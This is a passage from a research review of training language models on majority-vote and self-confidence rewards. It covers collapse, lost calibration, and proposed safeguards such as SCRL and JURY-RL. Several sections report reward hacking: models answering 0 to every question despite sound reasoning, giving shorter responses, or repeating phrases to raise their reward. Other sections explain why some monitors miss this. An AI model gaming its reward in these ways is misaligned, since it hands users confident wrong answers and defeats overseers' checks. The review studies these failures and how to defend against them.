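With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. In that first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions with a usable gold signal. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those 76.

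### The corrected cosine

Even two gold updates are far from parallel if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore divide the questions into two halves and calculate three cosines:

- X compares the vote update on one half with the gold update on the other.
- Y compares the gold updates on the two halves.
- Z compares the vote updates on the two halves.

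The corrected cosine is X / √(YZ). It estimates how closely the vote and gold updates would agree if they were computed from an unlimited number of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1. The table shows the results before training, with 95 percent intervals for the corrected value. Values above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Model | Gold and gold (Y) | Votes and gold (X) | Corrected cosine |
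|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On average, votes and gold labels pushed each of the five models in nearly the same direction. But the comparison leaves out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because gold labels give no update on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. If all 16 samples are wrong but disagree with one another, a majority vote still rewards one of the wrong answers. With the excluded questions added back, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, so an actual vote update is noisier than the table shows.

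### Random errors and errors with a pattern

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the 0/1 gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share using the same rule for every question, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine between each version's update and the original gold update.

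| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips left the direction intact. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its average becomes

(1 − 2ε) r + ε

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant ε drops out. If it doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size but keeps its direction. With 30 percent of the rewards flipped, the update is 40 percent as large.

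The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors reinforce one another. At a 30 percent error rate, the update points slightly away from the gold direction. On the same samples, majority votes gave the wrong reward 7.5 percent of the time, and their update had a corrected cosine of 0.997 with the gold direction.

Errors that share a pattern across questions don't always do this much damage. A separately trained reward model, which scores responses for quality, made errors at least as similar across questions as the length rule's, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. The damage also depends on how large the errors are and whether they point across the gold direction or along it.

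Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to work less well where many people share a misconception, but they tested only mathematics. A repeated reasoning mistake might have the same effect. If a model tends to leave out the last step in one kind of word problem, wrong majority answers to those problems could train it to leave out that step more often.

### From one update to a training run

Training on majority votes and training on gold labels can involve similar updates but produce different models. In Wilson and colleagues' paired runs of Qwen3-4B-Base, 20 steps of training raised the accuracy of single samples on MATH-500 by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with votes, but to 84.5 percent with gold labels. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90 percent of the gold-label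 gain on single samples but only about a quarter of the gain on majority answers. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in a shorter comparison, so random errors within each batch probably don't explain it.

One possible cause is that the errors build up over time. Across nine steps, the average cosine between vote errors from two different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors also grew slightly faster than it would have if their directions were unrelated. Nine steps are too few to show whether the effect continues.

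Despite falling behind, majority-vote training corrected some wrong majorities on new problems. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set, 66 had a wrong majority at the start. After 20 steps, 13 of these majorities (20 percent) had become correct, compared with about 7 percent expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities had become wrong. The corrections must have come through the shared weights, because the model had no votes on these problems to learn from.

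### Why repeated questions behave differently

Results on the training questions can look much worse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while models trained on them with TTRL. They compared problems on which accuracy started out good and then fell with problems the model newly learned to solve. The table shows each group as a share of MATH-500.

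| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

On problems where the Llama model's answers degraded or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely returned to the correct one.

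The 53.8 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because the same model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Both results can be true if many of the declines were small, or if the accuracy was measured earlier in training.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Wilson and colleagues' corrected majorities. Their short training run used each problem only once, and they counted corrections on problems outside the training set. TTRL trains on the same problems many times, so a wrong vote can push the model towards the same wrong answer each time. A question's own gradient also matters more in small batches. In batches of eight questions, it caused between 3 and 30 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-4B model, and the closely related model in Lin and colleagues'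 tests hardly degraded. None of these experiments varies repetition while keeping the model and batch size fixed, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

This distinction largely reconciles the different accounts. The sharpening theorem and the race between two answers apply to a question whose own votes dominate its training. The batch analysis applies to a question whose answers change mostly because of training on other questions. Hwang and colleagues' sets of 64 questions fall in between, since each question's answers still competed with one another, but training on the other questions often changed which answer won.

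### When errors might stop cancelling

Sharpening each question separately can reduce accuracy, but if every question ends on its initial majority answer, final accuracy equals the share of questions whose initial majority was correct. A model that starts with correct majorities on 50 of 100 questions should end with 50 percent accuracy. If its accuracy instead falls to near zero, some effect must be acting across questions.

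He et al. produced such a fall in an extreme experiment. They collected votes once for 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times without collecting new ones. The model's answers came to match the votes completely, while its accuracy on three competition benchmarks dropped to zero. Since those benchmarks were not part of training, the damage must have spread through the shared weights.

Collapse plausibly begins when the errors from different questions start to point in the same direction and so stop cancelling. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how this could happen in a simplified model. Each question has its own parameter, and all questions share another that moves their answers the same way. Every question pushes on the shared parameter, and these pushes roughly cancel as long as the leading answer differs between questions. But if many questions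 are still undecided, a slight excess of one answer can grow until it becomes the answer to every question.

Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. With majority-vote training, the network often collapsed to giving the same answer to every input. In a second version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the network's preference, so no change to the weights could push all answers the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, the collapses returned, and with a strong enough bias they occurred in almost every run.

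The common direction can be something other than a preference for one answer. When Ding added a bonus that kept the two answers balanced, the network stopped giving the same answer to every input, but it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

The evidence from pretrained language models is less direct. Letter frequencies changed in Hwang and colleagues' joint training, which shows that training on some questions can push a model towards particular answers on others. The vote errors in Wilson and colleagues' run were slightly related from step to step. But Ding did not test pretrained models, and Wilson and colleagues did not trace the errors in their run to a collapse, so the link between shared errors and collapse in language models is still an inference.

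## How training on agreement breaks down

Early in training on an agreement reward, accuracy usually rises with the reward. If training continues on a large set of questions, the reward tends to keep rising while accuracy falls, which researchers call collapse. Under majority vote, a group's average reward is the fraction of its samples that gave the most frequent answer, so a growing gap between the reward and accuracy on the same questions means that the model is becoming overconfident.

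### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. On three competition benchmarks, the majority-vote version at first matched or beat the gold-label version. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what a gold label would have given, also fell. Early in training, lucky hits can keep it high even when many votes are wrong, but it is zero on any question where all the samples give the same wrong answer.

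To find out whether better settings could prevent the fall, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of samples per question. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Combining the most stable choices only delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) use a mathematical model of training on a single problem and similarly conclude that raising the temperature changes how fast the answers collapse but does not prevent the collapse.

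The size of the training set made a clearer difference. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. At the end, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits He and colleagues' view that small sets change the model only locally.

Small training sets may be one reason why some early reports did not mention collapse. In May 2025, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, by Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, rewarded models for low entropy in their next-token predictions. Confidence and accuracy rose together on two mathematics benchmarks, one with 83 problems and one with 500. The later runs collapsed at close to 500 problems, so size may not be the whole explanation.

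### How different rewards fail

He et al. compared majority vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own tokens, tuning the settings separately for each. All five rewards eventually failed, in three different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
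| Sequence probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

Using sequence probability as the reward favours short responses because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

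Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates one to repeat phrases, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the model is almost certain of its next repetition. If a response of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.13 without improving the answer.

Majority vote depends only on final answers, so neither trick raises its reward directly. Self-certainty also declined slowly in this comparison, but that result may depend on the tuning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, including one where majority vote worked.

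### One answer to every question

The clearest case of reward hacking under majority vote comes from the same paper, in which Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question.

The model's reasoning was often still sound. On a question about how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed, the model derived the correct expression, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples had answered 0 too.

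The questions were not too hard for the model, since Rahman and colleagues had kept only those that it answered correctly in at least one and at most 15 of 16 attempts before training. But the reward depends only on the final answer, whether or not that answer follows from the reasoning. A state in which all samples agree is also hard to leave, because every advantage is then zero and only the weak penalty for drift can still change the model.

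Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) reported a similar collapse a year earlier in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, using majority votes as labels. Accuracy on separate competition problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the final accuracy reached with gold labels, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 and a few incoherent tokens, such as the word "espionage" in response to a question about perfect squares.

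Here the reasoning had disappeared along with the answers. The tokens before the box were close to random, so token entropy was high, but semantic entropy was zero. A monitor that checked only for falling token entropy would have missed this collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model earns the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question. A model that always answers correctly earns the same reward, as does one that gives a different wrong answer to each question but repeats it every time. The result therefore depends on which behavior is easiest to learn. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a constant answer becomes the easier option sooner on hard problems. On the easier MATH training set, the same model collapsed only after more than two passes through 12,000 problems.

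Wrong labels alone do not explain the constant answer. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answers and kept these labels fixed. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science still improved with 70 percent of the labels wrong. Fixed labels differ from question to question, so answering 0 every time would earn very little reward. Majority-vote labels change with the model's answers, so a model that always answers 0 would be rewarded every time.

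Answers to unrelated questions converged on 0 or 1, which also suggests that training pushed them all in a common direction, as in Ding's small network. But neither paper traced the updates that produced this convergence.

### Models that improved and models that failed

The outcome varied greatly between models. The table shows results of majority-vote training on questions separate from the tests.

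| Model | Training questions | Course of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Stable improvement | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improvement, then collapse after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Mathematics | Accuracy fell while the reward rose | Rahman and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | Reward accuracy stayed above 80 percent | He and colleagues |
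| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT | Mathematics | Improvement, then collapse | He and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | Collapse by step 40 | He and colleagues |

Rahman and colleagues report in their main text that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved when trained on science, but their appendix describes only the mathematics run as stable. A larger model isn't necessarily more stable. Shafayat and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base stayed stable when trained on MATH but collapsed when trained on DAPO.

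The Llama result seems to conflict with the four-point gain that Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured for the same model. The two tests used different training questions and settings, and a shorter run can end before the decline begins.

Qwen models generally lasted longer than Llama models before breaking down, apparently because of their earlier training and not their architecture. In both families, versions fine-tuned on example responses outlasted the base models. Rahman and colleagues directly tested the effect of earlier training, using the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced clear gains, but not when the second stage had shown only the final solutions to the same problems.

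A model's starting accuracy matters too. Qwen3-4B hardly degraded in the runs by Lin and colleagues, who point out that it already solved 74.4 percent of its problems reliably before training.

He et al. propose the time to collapse, measured as the number of steps until reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, as a quick test of a base model. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from training on gold labels. They describe the test as needing no gold labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with gold labels.

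### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

A model can become overconfident even if its accuracy never falls. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using majority votes and, separately, gold labels. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster with votes than with gold labels. With votes, it soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy then levelled off at around step 125. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent on this and two other benchmarks, in each case after training on that benchmark's test problems.

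| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 33.1 | 59.1 |
| Majority vote | 22.1 | 52.3 | 80.4 |
| Gold labels | 62.7 | 82.6 | 90.8 |

The model trained on gold labels could learn the answers to these problems, so the gap overstates how much better gold labels are for teaching mathematics. The second row is more informative about confidence. Majority-vote training nearly tripled accuracy on AIME 2024, but if the samples were almost unanimous by the end, nearly four in five of the unanimous answers were wrong.

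Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on AIME 2024. Accuracy held steady, but on nearly every problem the model ended up giving a single answer. The majority share is then close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Loss of the uncertainty signal

Semantic entropy is useful only if answers vary more on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. An agreement reward removes variation from both. The sharpening formula shows how quickly this can affect a score based on ten samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer to another with probability 0.6, and its remaining answers scatter. Each idealised update with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 2.72.

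| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability after four updates | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Chance that ten samples all agree, before | 35% | 0.6% |
| Chance that ten samples all agree, after | 98% | 89% |

On a test split equally between these two kinds of question, the AUROC of the majority share would fall from 0.95 to 0.55. A little information remains, because the right answer is still the more probable of the two. A thousand samples would include about 2 minority answers on the first question and 12 on the second, but with ten samples the two questions usually look identical.

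If the model ends up answering 0 to every question, semantic entropy is zero for all of them and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however many answers are sampled.

Few studies measure this loss directly. Papers on agreement rewards usually report the reward, the accuracy and sometimes the token entropy, but not the AUROC of semantic entropy before and after training. Prabhudesai and colleagues observed confidence and accuracy rising together during training, but both averages can rise while a model's confident answers become no more likely to be right than its less confident ones.

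Two related experiments found smaller effects. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies models that train repeatedly on their own output, without an agreement reward. After five rounds, a model that started out calibrated became overconfident by about 5 percentage points. Its confidence still ranked answers almost as well as before, much as the probabilities keep their order in the early part of the example above. The paper describes the change as a shift in the model's temperature, which a user can partly correct by refitting the temperature without labels.

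Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured semantic entropy before and after reinforcement learning with gold labels. They trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA. They converted the entropy H into a confidence of e^(−H), which is 1 when all samples agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two answers. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

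| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

Reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily destroy the signal, even though theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809 on HotpotQA, where accuracy also improved most, but fell from 0.736 to 0.696 on a set of real Google searches. Little can be inferred from these results about agreement rewards, because the training used gold labels, which never reward a wrong answer for being repeated.

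The effect on declining to answer is also an inference. In the earlier example, declining the 20 questions with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 60 to 69 percent. If training makes the samples agree on every question, all the entropy scores are the same, and using them to choose 20 questions to decline is no better than choosing at random. With a fixed cut-off set before this training, the program would accept almost every answer, because almost every question would have entropy below the cut-off.

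### Correct answers that disappear

Voting and checking both depend on a model's samples containing different answers. Lin and colleagues measured how fast these alternatives disappear when Llama 3.2 3B Instruct trains on MATH-500. The correct answer made up 41.1 percent of the samples while the majority answers were still changing often, but only 3.3 percent after the majorities settled. These figures must describe only the problems at risk, since the model's overall accuracy ended at 52 percent.

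If every such problem had these average rates, ten samples would include the correct answer 99.5 percent of the time before the majorities settled and only 29 percent afterwards. Hwang and Hwang stress that no program for picking the best of several samples can recover an answer that none of them contains.

Majority-vote training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B involved a trade-off on MATH-500. The ordinary version was right more often on a single attempt than a version that earned a bonus for rare answers, but it solved fewer problems within 32 attempts. Someone who needs one quick answer may accept that loss, but it matters more if a proof checker or a person will examine several candidates.

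Training on agreement can raise average accuracy by making a model more consistent on problems it already solves reliably, even as it gets worse at others. Across three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues classed 44.5 percent of problems as reliably solved from the start, 21.6 percent as degraded and only 0.7 percent as newly learned.

Training can also fall short when a model's output stays varied. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with gold labels, Llama's reasoning stayed more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. A language model used as a judge rated many of Llama's correct answers as unsupported by their reasoning.

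### Monitoring a model trained on agreement

The majority share is highest when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong, so it can't reveal this failure in a model trained to maximise it. Semantic entropy has the same problem because it is lowest when all the answers share a meaning. Anyone who relied on either measure before training needs to test it again on graded questions afterwards, because the earlier AUROC was measured on a different model.

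Some of these failures can be detected without an answer key. Comparing final answers across unrelated questions would expose a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one that has a different wrong answer for each question and repeats it in every sample. Comparing each answer with its own reasoning would have caught the sucrose example, but would miss a consistent error when the reasoning supports the wrong answer.

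Changes during training can also signal a fall in accuracy. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the KL divergence from the original model jumped just as accuracy began to fall. Lin and colleagues tracked the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, which rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy visibly declined. But the flip rate also drops when a model settles on correct answers, so a low value shows only that the answers have stopped changing.

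A copy of the model saved before training can still provide an estimate of uncertainty that the reward has not distorted. If the saved copy's sampled answers vary on a question that the trained model always answers the same way, the trained model's consistency may have come from the training and not from knowledge. This comparison will wrongly flag questions where training helped, and it will miss any error that the original model already made consistently.

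## Ways to keep training from reinforcing a wrong consensus

Researchers have tried to prevent these failures at every stage, from choosing the training questions to monitoring the run. Most safeguards use only the model's own samples. These can slow or redirect sharpening, but they can't separate a wrong answer from a right one that the model gives equally often. A few add outside information, such as a formal proof or worked solutions with known answers.

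### Choosing the questions

EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions on which the most common answer may lead only by chance. The lower threshold removes questions on which nearly all the samples agree. If seven of eight samples agree, for example, the entropy is 0.38, out of a maximum of 2.08, and the remaining sample would have an advantage of −2.65. Skipping the question avoids training the model against that sample's answer, which may be correct.

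A false consensus passes this filter if the model is only moderately confident in it. Eight answers split 5, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90, whichever answer is right. The entropy falls below the lower threshold only after the answers have become nearly unanimous, which is too late to keep training from reinforcing a wrong majority.

Hwang and colleagues suggest another way to choose questions. Their simulation estimates before training which answer the model will settle on for each question, so it can identify those where the outcome is still uncertain. A developer could then use labels or extra exploration on those questions. Labels would add outside information, while exploration would only keep the model producing other answers for longer. So far the forecast covers only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

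### Training on a small set

In the experiments by He and colleagues, the runs that stayed stable used at most 128 questions and repeated them most often. Every run had 600 updates of 32 questions each, so the model trained on the smallest set, of 32 questions, 600 times and on the largest, of 16,384, only about once. Repetition alone therefore doesn't cause collapse. The difference in stability between 32 and 512 questions held across three random seeds.

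Agreement rewards are well suited to test-time training, as in TTRL, because training on small sets of problems is stable. He et al. tested this by training a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The majority-vote reward and the accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024.

Training on a small set of questions protects the model's general ability, but it doesn't correct the model's answers to those questions. In the run that He and colleagues started from 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong, anyone who asked the trained model those questions would have received confident wrong answers.

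Test-time training can also be unstable. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the Minerva Math problems. Accuracy rose from 10.1 percent before training to a peak of 14.5 percent, then fell.

### Requiring a stronger majority

GRPO gives rarer results more weight, so it reinforces weak majorities more than strong ones, even though weak majorities are more likely to be wrong.

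Yan and colleagues address this with SCRL, short for Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning. It has two main rules:

- SCRL rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.
- It penalises an answer that has less than 12.5 percent of the samples, provided that the responses leading to it have at least average token entropy.

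The second condition is meant to spare rare answers that the model reached with confidence. The full reward for a sample is

R = p × (1 if its answer is the accepted majority) + (p − 0.125) × (1 if its answer is penalised) − 0.1 × (h − h̄)

Here p is the answer's share of the samples, h is the average token entropy of the responses that gave it, and h̄ is the average over all responses to the question.

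Suppose 32 samples give answer A ten times, answer B nine times and thirteen other answers once each. Majority voting would give A an advantage of +1.48 and every other answer −0.67. SCRL doesn't accept A as the majority answer, because only 31 percent of the samples give it. Each answer that appears only once and has high token entropy gets a reward of about −0.09. A and B get rewards of about zero, which is above the group's average, so training makes both more likely without choosing between them.

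The table shows accuracy in percent after test-time training on each benchmark, with 32 samples per vote. The Minerva figure for TTRL on the 7-billion-parameter model is its peak accuracy.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
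| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 25.4 |

SCRL helped most where TTRL did badly. Its average lead on the larger model is 7.7 points, but only 2.8 without Minerva Math. The AIME results are imprecise because ten points on that test correspond to three problems.

The penalties seem to matter more than the stricter majority rule. Removing the penalties cut the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4 to 1.2 percent, while removing the majority rule cut it to 3.9 percent and slightly raised accuracy on AMC. When the answers scatter, a wrong answer is easier to recognise than a right one, and on AMC the penalised answers were almost always wrong.

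The strict rule can also withhold rewards from correct answers. Yan and colleagues blame this for the smaller model's result on Minerva Math, where rounding and equivalent formulas split the correct answer into several clusters.

SCRL uses no outside information, so a wrong answer with 60 percent of the samples and a clear lead still earns a reward. Its entropy term can also favour an answer on little evidence. If 32 samples split evenly between two answers, SCRL neither rewards nor penalises either answer, and only the entropy term separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns even a tiny difference in that term into an advantage of +1 for the answer with the lower token entropy and −1 for the other.

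### Comparing votes across paraphrases

Co-Reward, a method from 2025, also samples answers to a reworded version of each question. In He and colleagues' formula, a sample earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded version.

Suppose the original wording of a question produces the answer 40 five times and 25 three times, while a paraphrase produces 25 six times and 40 twice. Under Co-Reward, both answers earn one point, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Ordinary majority vote would have reinforced 40 under the original wording. Co-Reward filters out errors that depend on the wording, but if both wordings produce 40, it rewards 40 in full.

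Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, describe a stricter version in which the majority answer under each wording serves as the label for the other. In the example, this would reward 25 under the original wording and 40 under the paraphrase. They tested Co-Reward on three models, and its average score was about two points higher than majority vote's on one model and slightly lower on the other two.

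They also observe that such methods usually delay reward hacking without preventing it, because a shortcut can spread to every wording. A model that answers 0 to every question will also answer 0 to every paraphrase, and Co-Reward adds no outside information that could show the answer is wrong.

### Letting a proof decide

JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues' method, uses the vote only to propose an answer. A separate system translates the problem and the proposed answer into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, as in majority vote. JURY-RL checks only the leading answer, so each group needs only one verification.

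A failed search doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the search may be at fault. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward, called ResZero, based on the answers outside the majority:

- Majority samples: r = −cα + cα²
- Other samples: r = α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the majority share and c is 0.01. For a non-majority sample, z is the fraction of the other non-majority samples that share its answer, and z̄ is the average of z over all non-majority samples. The rewards in a group add up to zero.

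If a group of eight samples splits 5, 2 and 1 across three answers, α = 0.625. Of the three samples outside the majority, the two that agree each match one of the other two, so z = 0.5 for both. The third matches neither, so z = 0, and the average z̄ is 0.33. The rewards are −0.002 for the majority answer, +0.108 for the answer given twice and −0.204 for the answer given once. The table shows the resulting advantages.

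| Outcome of the proof search | Answer given five times | Answer given twice | Answer given once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof found | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| No proof found | −0.03 | +1.20 | −2.26 |

Without a proof, training makes the majority answer only slightly less likely and strongly reinforces the runner-up. This helps if the runner-up is correct, but if the model gave the correct answer only once, training suppresses it.

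Other splits give different results. If the three samples outside the majority all differ, z is zero for each of them, and only the small penalty on the majority separates the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this difference, so the majority gets −0.77 and the others get +1.29, the exact reverse of majority vote. Training would then make a correct majority answer less likely if Lean could not confirm it. If all eight samples agree, they all get the same reward, whether or not the answer is proved, so JURY-RL neither corrects nor reinforces an error that the model repeats in every sample.

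Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table shows average percentage scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Co-Reward | 34.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 |
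| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL, no reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| JURY-RL, majority vote without a proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on gold labels on these averages. When given several attempts per mathematics problem, all three models solved more problems after JURY-RL than after gold-label training, so JURY-RL seems to have preserved more variety.

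Under Chen and colleagues' formula, rewarding the majority answer when no proof is found should be the same as ordinary majority vote, because the majority then earns 1 whether or not there is a proof. Yet the two versions differ by more than seven points on Qwen2.5-7B in the table. Chen and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse, but that doesn't explain why the scores differ when both versions should reward the same answers. The runs may have used different settings, or results may vary a lot from run to run. If results vary that much, the smaller gaps between the fallback rewards are weak evidence that ResZero is better.

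A proof adds outside information because its validity doesn't depend on how many samples agree. The complete system is less reliable than the Lean proof checker, however, because a faulty translation into Lean can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Of the answers the system accepted during training, 84.5 percent were right, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model used as a judge. The system accepted 88.0 percent of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1 percent. The method also requires problems that can be stated formally, which excludes most questions outside mathematics and programming.

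### Having the model check its own answers

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. He et al. tested whether a model can exploit this difference on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, finding a way to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, but checking 3 × 7 + 5 takes two steps. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, each model received a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward.

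Both models learned more this way than from a reward for confidence in their own tokens. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found solutions that it wrongly approved. Their accuracy then recovered to above 50 percent, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60 percent accuracy and reached over 80. It worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base model worked with only one.

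He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, but here the same model produces and checks the answers. Self-verification adds information only to the extent that the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. A program that calculated the value of each expression would be a fully independent check. On a factual question, a model that consistently answers that Toronto is the capital of Canada would probably approve that answer when checking it. He and colleagues didn't compare self-verification with majority vote on this task, so any advantage over agreement rewards is untested.

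### Preparing the model before reinforcement learning

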